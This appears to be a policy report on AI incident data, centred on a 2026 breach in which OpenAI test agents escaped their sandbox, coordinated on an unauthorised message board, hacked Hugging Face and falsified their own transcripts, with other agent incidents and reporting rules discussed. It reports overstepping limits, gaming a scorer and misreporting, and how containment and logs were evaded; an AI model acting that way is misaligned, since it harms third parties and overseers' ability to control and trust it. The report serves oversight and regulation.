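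In that later step, they read the reports as an expert might and identified the main turning points in California, such as when the robotaxi company Cruise arrived in 2022 and left in 2023. They conclude that expert panels should determine the phase, with statistics as one input. This conclusion is plausible, but they already knew the official figures when they read the reports, so the reading was not a blind test.

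There is no official count of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) to check incident data against. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents and used the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub to estimate how widely the tools had spread. They used Google searches to adjust for media attention. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, whereas the raw counts surged only in 2023. The timing held up when they varied their settings, but bookmarks are a poor measure of how many people make deepfakes. Their six-phase rules classified the harm as "mitigated", but they overrode this and chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level. That judgement is reasonable, but it is not a result of the model.

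Mengesha and colleagues dealt with the missing denominator by asking a narrower question. They estimated how many chatbot conversations in the United States involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot responded badly.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
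| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose while harm per conversation fell, a pattern the researchers call "mitigating". Their simulation assigned a probability of 59% to this label, 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating", which means that harm per conversation rises and use does not fall.

The estimate depends heavily on OpenAI's data. The researchers took OpenAI's figure for how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning and applied it to every chatbot. They multiplied the number of conversations by OpenAI's ratings of its own models' answers. The number of conversations cancels out when they calculate the share with a bad response, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from those ratings. The improvement may be real, but almost none of the evidence for it comes from the incident databases. The researchers also tried the method on AI-assisted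 cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not classify either.

A database can also prompt news coverage. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### What companies and authorities did afterwards

Incident reports also describe how people respond to harm, which is useful to know even without an incident rate. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined 9,705 articles from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC. They used a language model to extract the responses mentioned in each article, found some in 6,893 of them, and sorted the responses with an MIT taxonomy of safety measures. That taxonomy came from published frameworks, so it covered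 what experts recommend more than what companies do.

The researchers had to add four categories: withdrawing or restricting a system, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial and market measures, and denying responsibility. Of the 23,994 labels they assigned, 9,629 fell under new headings and 14,365 under existing ones. They describe this as a 67% expansion, which is the ratio of new labels to existing ones. As a share of all labels, 40% did not fit the original taxonomy.

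This is useful evidence that the frameworks omit common responses, including an unhelpful one. It does not answer the question in the title, because the researchers did not measure whether any response prevented another incident. They also counted by article, so a company's denial could count 50 times if 50 articles in the collection mentioned it.

### The missing details about agents

General databases rarely record what an AI agent was allowed to do, what triggered the failure or whether a safeguard was in place. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection with fields for these details and for the agent's role and degree of autonomy. Merging 115 duplicates reduced the 602 candidate records to 487, all disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Every record includes a source and a supporting quotation.

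The registry also separates harm that someone suffered from harm that researchers only showed to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The registry counts this as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to customers, so they recorded this as a demonstration.

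Someone suffered harm in 184 of the 487 records (38%). These included 179 of the 202 records of attacks seen in the wild and failures without an attacker, but only 5 of the 285 records of vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. The overall 38% therefore depends mainly on how much security researchers publish, and is a poor measure of how dangerous it is to use an agent.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. It contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared these failures with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents, and found that every test involved an attacker. A developer whose agent passed them all would still not know whether it might delete a database without being attacked.

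However, the sources often lacked the information needed to fill in an added field. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources had no information about what had happened to any safeguard, and no source established what level of access the agent had to its tools. Investigators would usually need the operator's logs to determine the level of access. The researchers searched in English, and they disclose a conflict of interest because they work for a company that sells security products for agents.

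### What a regulator can conclude

One well-documented record can establish that a kind of harm happens and how it came about. Several similar records can be an early warning. The AI Incident Database had 2 records that matched the self-harm question in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The increase was a good reason to investigate, but it could not establish how many people were affected.

Regulators can't use the counts to rank developers by safety. If two chatbots are equally safe but one has ten times as many users, the more widely used one will probably appear in far more records. A company that encourages researchers to publish flaws may also look worse than a secretive competitor. In the Agent Incident Registry, a single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, and none of those 75 involved realised harm.

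Incident records are also weak evidence about unprecedented disasters. The AI Incident Database normally excludes forecasts, failed benchmark tests and demonstrations that harm nobody, so an absence of AI-enabled epidemics from its records is little reassurance that none will happen.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the counts can be treated as a lower bound, because so many harms go unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably understates most kinds of harm. This is convincing for self-harm, where they found four individual cases in the OECD monitor but estimated millions of bad responses. It is less convincing for rare events that attract intense coverage, such as deaths caused by robotaxis, because duplicates could push the count above the true number. Analysts should therefore remove duplicates and check the allegations before treating a count as a minimum.

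Confirmed incidents give a minimum for total losses, and that minimum can be enough to justify a cheap rule. Suppose a database contains 100 confirmed cases from one year in which a hospital's AI agent caused a loss of £50,000, and similar losses are likely next year. The total is at least £5 million. A reporting duty that costs £0.2 million and prevents 5% of the losses would save at least £250,000, so it would pay for itself even if the database were complete. An audit that costs £2 million and prevents 20% would save only £1 million on the confirmed cases. But a ministry could not reject the audit on that basis, because the audit would cover its cost if the database had missed half of the losses.

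## The Hugging Face breach: what an investigation could establish

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no one had told them to. Investigators had more than a thousand of the operator's logs, which public incident records rarely include. Less than seven weeks after the breach, OpenAI and a small outside team each published a long report. The reports provide strong evidence of what the agents did, weaker evidence of why it happened, and little evidence of how likely it is to happen again.

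### From the breach to the reports

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI system must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of their isolated test environment through flaws in an internal software service, then got into Hugging Face using login credentials left exposed online.

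| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber evaluations after repairing an earlier compromise |
| 8 July | Agents begin exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, and Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
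| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 29 July | The outside team and OpenAI agree on an investigation |
| 26 August | Both reports appear |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered its connection to the breach almost by accident. While investigating a 19 July alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's own systems, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its records of the attack contained the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had collected matching traces separately, which makes the attribution unusually firm for a cyberattack.

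### Who chose the questions

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the outside inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

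OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response.

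Fortune (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, which accurately describes the evidence, since nearly all the transcripts date from that week. The outside team did not investigate the agents' use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, or their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the team's report. It limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the team's private version had over 100, and it withheld details of how the main model was trained. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. That assurance is useful, but it covers only the questions they were allowed to answer.

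### The data an inquiry needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (August 2025) says investigators should be able to get activity logs, details of the system, and information about the tools it used. The outside team had some of each.

| Data | What it helps establish | What the outside team had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What each agent did, and in what order | Transcripts and the message board | A small part of most transcripts; exact times for most actions |
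| System details | How the developer trained, configured and instructed the agents | The models' identities, the task instructions and staff interviews | Any chance to run the main model |
| Tool information | What the agents could reach, and what each command did | Recorded commands and their outputs | Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |

What an investigation can establish depends as much on who selects the logs as on how many there are. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then another 200 or so, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the team traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents' transcripts were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it used a simpler rule and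 supplied the transcript of every agent that matched a search for the board's location.

The team then drew 100 messages at random and found the likely author of 99. They conclude that the agents in their dataset account for well over 95% of the board's activity. That claim is slightly too strong, because 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of 94.6%, but it is a large improvement on 30%.

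The team also learned on the third visit that agents had tampered with their own transcripts. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had made the record show a false result for a command, and the most advanced technique let it run a different command from the one on record. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, the team would have treated those records as sound in its report. The team found only small, obvious tests of tampering, which is only moderately reassuring because skilful tampering would be harder to spot. OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the copy much, but can't rule it out.

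Another weakness is that the team relied on AI agents to read the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lying by the AI analysts but aren't confident they would have caught it. An easy check would be to give a random sample of the transcripts to another developer's model and to human readers, and compare the answers.

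### What the agents did

The basic facts are well established despite these gaps. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and they sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

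An AI classifier produced the figure of 700, so it could be off by dozens. Even without the classifier, the messages, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own records all indicate a large joint attack. OpenAI also says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The two reports differ on some details. OpenAI writes that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues write that it found two working ones. Both could be right if most of the 14 had expired, but OpenAI also writes that the agent confirmed the associated accounts' access. The reports don't contain enough detail to settle this, but a regulator could settle it from the logs.

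### Stated reasons and actual causes

Evidence about motive comes mainly from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works towards an answer or action. The team had AI analysts label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about ExploitGym's scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
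| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to pick one main reason for each agent, they chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail. They note that the two reasons were often hard to tell apart, since an old record could also reveal how the scoring worked.

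They conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder had instead reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions. In its August report, OpenAI still mentions solutions among the things the agents were looking for.

The agents' actions support the outside team's reading better than the labels do. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so most had little need to steal one. They kept going because they had inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them attacked another company for clues about this check. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had generated.

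A model's stated reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. One agent in the July attack noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The other agents' example may have led it to continue. Or training may have made the model so persistent that it would have continued anyway, and the reasoning it wrote down had no influence on the decision.

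Researchers could test this by running the same model again with solvable tasks, or without messages from other agents, and counting how many runs turned into attacks. The outside team could not do this because OpenAI had encrypted the main model and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. OpenAI did not announce that it had deleted the model, so the experiment may still be possible.

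An agent's stated reasoning is better evidence of what information it was working with than logs of its behaviour. The transcripts contain lines such as "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and the team found that agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. In July, after Hugging Face published its technical account, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work to be cheating, and a Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's logs could support that impression, since they showed fairly cautious behaviour.

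The absence of evidence in the transcripts is harder to interpret. An automated search found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did. The finding that none did is fairly solid, because an alert would have left a trace. The search also found little reasoning about how to deceive people, but this is weaker evidence about the agents' behaviour, because an agent can mislead someone without writing down a plan.

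### Training and organisational choices

The agents' tasks probably helped start the cheating. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received such a task. This explanation is plausible and many examples support it, but nobody has compared these agents with a group that had only solvable tasks.

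Most of what the public knows about training comes from OpenAI's own report. The company had trained the main model, a research model, to be persistent and to work with other agents. An unauthorised message board and a route to the internet were available during some of that training, so the model may have learned to look for both. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, so the research model's particular training was not necessary for taking part, though it could still have mattered for starting or organising the attack. Comparing the two models would require knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, and neither report gives those numbers.

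The evidence on organisational failures is more direct. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, investigators found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the affected service. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations three days after the outage. It writes that leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to act on several warnings.

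These admissions are credible because they embarrass the company that made them. But they may be incomplete, and the outside team had no mandate to check them. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. No independent party has published an account of who knew what in June or why the evaluations restarted so soon.

### What one case says about the next

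In the days before the attack, OpenAI unintentionally tested whether closing known holes would stop the agents. On 6 July, it switched to a fresh copy of the compromised service, which erased the old message board, and it had already blocked the known way in. The first agents in the outside team's dataset started at around 21:00 on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, about 20 hours later, agents were communicating again by a new method, and others soon found a new route to the internet.

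This supports the warning from researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. However, OpenAI had left the agents a shared service through which they could still exchange messages, so this does not show that all security measures are futile. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems using material the first group had left behind, so this second failure was not independent of the first.

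A regulator can conclude from this case alone that agents under test can break out, coordinate in their hundreds and attack a company that has nothing to do with the test. A regulator could also ask other developers about the conditions identified in this case, such as impossible tasks, shared services and logs that agents can alter.

An investigation can't establish how common such breaches are. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, the 700 attackers made up 3.5%, and if it launched 80,000, less than 1%. Neither figure is the probability that an agent will attack someone, because the agents recruited one another. One agent's discovery set off hundreds of others, so statistically the attack was closer to one event than to 700.

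The more useful denominator would be the number of comparable test campaigns. If AI developers had run 100 and only this one had ended in a breach, the data would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4% per campaign. Other breaches in 2026 suggest that the count of breaches should be higher than one, but no developer has published how many campaigns it runs. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The evidence her team collected justifies calling it a major warning shot, but the investigation did not test her forecast that it might be the last.

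### Air accident inquiries and the case for voluntary ones

After an airline crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) decides what to examine, and it can compel companies to hand over evidence. The manufacturer's engineers help with the technical work, but the NTSB writes the analysis, and the manufacturer has no right to delete any of it. Aircraft carry protected recorders that store data in a set format. The law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to stay silent.

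The outside team at OpenAI had none of these powers. It depended on the company for entry, data, computing power and permission to publish. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but aviation investigators do not face the same pressure, because they do not need an invitation.

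The voluntary approach had advantages. The investigators arrived on the evening they reached the agreement and published four weeks later, while major air accident inquiries commonly take a year or more. Speed matters especially in AI, because a report that appeared after 18 months would describe models that developers had long since replaced. OpenAI also handed over unredacted transcripts, let its researchers talk, and twice invited the team back when the data was inadequate. A company facing a hostile inquiry might have had its lawyers dispute every request.

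It is less clear that a developer would be as candid about a breach that only it knew about. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, and Hugging Face held records that could have exposed a false account. A developer whose agents compromised only its own systems would face no such check. The activity inside OpenAI after 13 July fits that description, and no outside investigator has publicly examined it.

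Some of aviation's protections would cause little delay. Developers could keep logs on systems that their agents cannot reach, and investigators could use their own rule to choose transcripts from the first day. A law could also let an independent body set the dates and questions, and prevent what staff tell it from being used in court. OpenAI would still have had good reason to withhold details of unpatched software flaws, but not to decide which weeks the investigators could examine.

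## Incident-reporting rules tested on the breaches of 2026

OpenAI voluntarily let outside investigators study the Hugging Face breach, and American law probably did not require the company to report it. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own. These laws mostly cover deaths, injuries or very large losses, but the breaches of 2026 were alarming mainly because developers had lost control of their agents.

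### Triggers and deadlines

SB 53 makes frontier developers report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or sooner if lives are at imminent risk. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, changes or removes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
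2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Deception is the only trigger that can apply before anyone is harmed. The law also limits "catastrophic risk" to dangers of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

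New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). An earlier version of New York's act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Two reporting duties rely on this definition. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).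 Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report to national market surveillance authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets the number of days for reporting an incident, which Article 55 does not specify.

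| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
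| EU Code of Practice | Providers that signed it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |

One event can fall under both European duties. Suppose the hospital's agent corrupts a drug record, a patient dies, and the agent counts as a high-risk system. The company that sold the agent would have ten days to tell a national authority, and the developer of the underlying model might also have to tell the AI Office.

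The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition undefined or vague. Under Article 73, the reporting period starts once the provider knows of the event and finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the provider may send an incomplete report first, which makes a short deadline easier to meet.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 assumes an incident involves one system and one event. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and pushed up prices, although none had failed. They also found no channel for users or researchers to report what a provider had missed.

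### Hugging Face under each rule

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, so the breach clearly did not meet the triggers that require injury or catastrophe.

It is less clear whether the deception trigger was met. Some agents falsified their own transcripts during a test of hacking skill. Because the test was not designed to measure deception, the exception for evaluations may not apply. If it doesn't, the duty to report depends on whether the tampering demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a matter of judgement. A developer that investigates less thoroughly might never discover such tampering, and so would not know to report it.

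New York's and Illinois' laws set shorter deadlines, but the event probably would not have triggered them either. The victim had clearer duties than the attacker. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* points out that British and European rules on personal data breaches apply equally to a company such as Hugging Face whether an AI agent or a person attacks it.

The breach does not fit easily into the EU AI Act's list of harms unless the intrusion counts as serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that these guidelines are not binding. They cite an article in the legal publication Lawfare for the view that the definition arguably would not cover the breach. However, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about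 this case. Its subtitle states that the breach was reportable and that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI notified the AI Office. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public a day after connecting the attack to its own agents, so its notice came well within the code's five-day deadline.

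OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report on RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

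Also in May, thousands of OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on a German wiki that they were only allowed to read. Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not report this incident either. But The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had an incident report from the company. The spokesperson may have meant the report on Hugging Face, or OpenAI may have sent another one after the story broke.

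### The European inquiry

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, almost three weeks after the breach ended. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August. These requests for documents are legally binding, and the Commission can make them before deciding whether to open proceedings. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic in October. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission had found the companies' voluntary information insufficient.

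The Commission wants to know how many incidents happened, which affected European companies, and how the developers have since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received the replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Earlier reports of an EU "investigation" were therefore premature if they meant formal proceedings. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law, but if it does, it could fine them up to 3% of their yearly turnover.

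The companies' best defence may be that the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This makes practical sense, since a hacked company is no better off because the model that attacked it is unreleased. But it makes the duty depend on where the agents end up. If they had broken out and reached only a server in Texas, the same failure of containment might have been exempt.

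This problem applies to only part of the breach, because some of the agents ran on a model that was already publicly available. Bloomberg's sources also mention a theory under which the Commission would treat the breaches as evidence of poor risk assessment during internal research. The companies could then be at fault even if they had no duty to report.

### How long the news took

Several other incidents took much longer than Hugging Face to reach the public or the people affected. 观察者网's *美国AI频频“越界”，欧盟准备出手* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic checked more than 141,000 records of cyber tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three intrusions into other organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes two other cases. An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice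 copy of a US government form submitted applications through the real State Department website when the copy failed to load. Another sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

| Event | When it happened | How it came to light | Delay | Rule that might apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's fourth known intrusion | January | Anthropic widened its review | About six months or more | Article 55, if it covers tests |
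| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | May | An outside report | About three months or more | Article 55; accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported it |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems | May | Independent researchers | Over three months | Article 55; no formal report |
| Gemini hacks three companies in an outside laboratory's test | May | The Wall Street Journal asked Google | About four months | Article 55, if it covers tests |
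| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | May and August | Anthropic told the government | Public in October | None clearly |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Mid-2026 | OpenAI told the government | 84 days | None clearly |
| Claude's intrusions into three organisations | Before 30 July | Anthropic checked its test records | Public on 30 July | Article 55, if it covers tests |
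| Anthropic model sends the police a false tip | 18 July | Anthropic noticed after 72 days | Police told in early October | None clearly |

The list omits unauthorised actions by agents that Meta has disclosed, and incidents at independent model evaluators that the EU's technology commissioner has mentioned. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 disclosures by four developers between July and October. It estimates that the true number is above 80 and that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. The article was written by a security company executive who sells protection against such incidents, so its tally needs independent checking.

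Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold in the US state laws, and that no federal law clearly requires a report. Much of the delay would have remained even under a lower threshold, because the deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, not when it happens. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened and about a month after discovering it. A 72-hour limit would have cut the wait to about 57 days. The Philadelphia police would have heard only a few days sooner, because Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip, so better monitoring would have helped them far more than a shorter deadline.

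A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic had incidents to disclose because it reviewed its records, and a rival that never did so would have had fewer to report. Spot checks by a regulator would not easily correct this. If each of the three intrusions was in a separate record, a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,000 records would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them.

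### Incidents defined by what the agent did

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the document uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order told federal agencies to do so. The most useful part of the document is its definition of an incident, which does not require harm.

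National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. A control near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system or its information, a control incident originates with the AI system.

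Suppose the hospital's agent cannot open a patient's file, so it finds an administrator's password and uses it to get in. Nobody told it to, so this is a control incident even if the patient benefits. If a permission check blocks the attempt at the last moment, it is probably a near miss. If the agent uses the password because a gang hid an instruction in a referral letter, the action is neither, because the agencies treat actions directed by an attacker as instructed.

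This exclusion separates problems with different remedies, since better filtering of letters would not stop an agent from exceeding its limits unprompted. TechRadar objects that the exclusion leaves out events that matter to victims. The hospital would care about both problems, so a reporting law that borrows the definition should also require reports of serious attacks through hidden instructions.

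The Hugging Face breach was clearly a control incident. The event of 26 May, when OpenAI staff saw an agent use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet, was arguably one too. If OpenAI had reported that event promptly, officials would have had about six weeks' warning before the attack. They might not have acted on it, since OpenAI itself missed the event's significance.

Several practices address problems that the outside investigators ran into. Developers should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct what each agent did. They should also preserve model weights, test environments, and records of actions the system rejected. They should have people verify key facts, and also check those facts with models from a different family than the one involved in the incident.

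The agencies also recommend finding the root cause before restarting. A developer would verify that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them, and then write a report on what failed. Incidents during training are harder to fix, because penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to evade the monitor rather than stop the behaviour. The agencies therefore want fixes that do not make future misbehaviour harder to detect.

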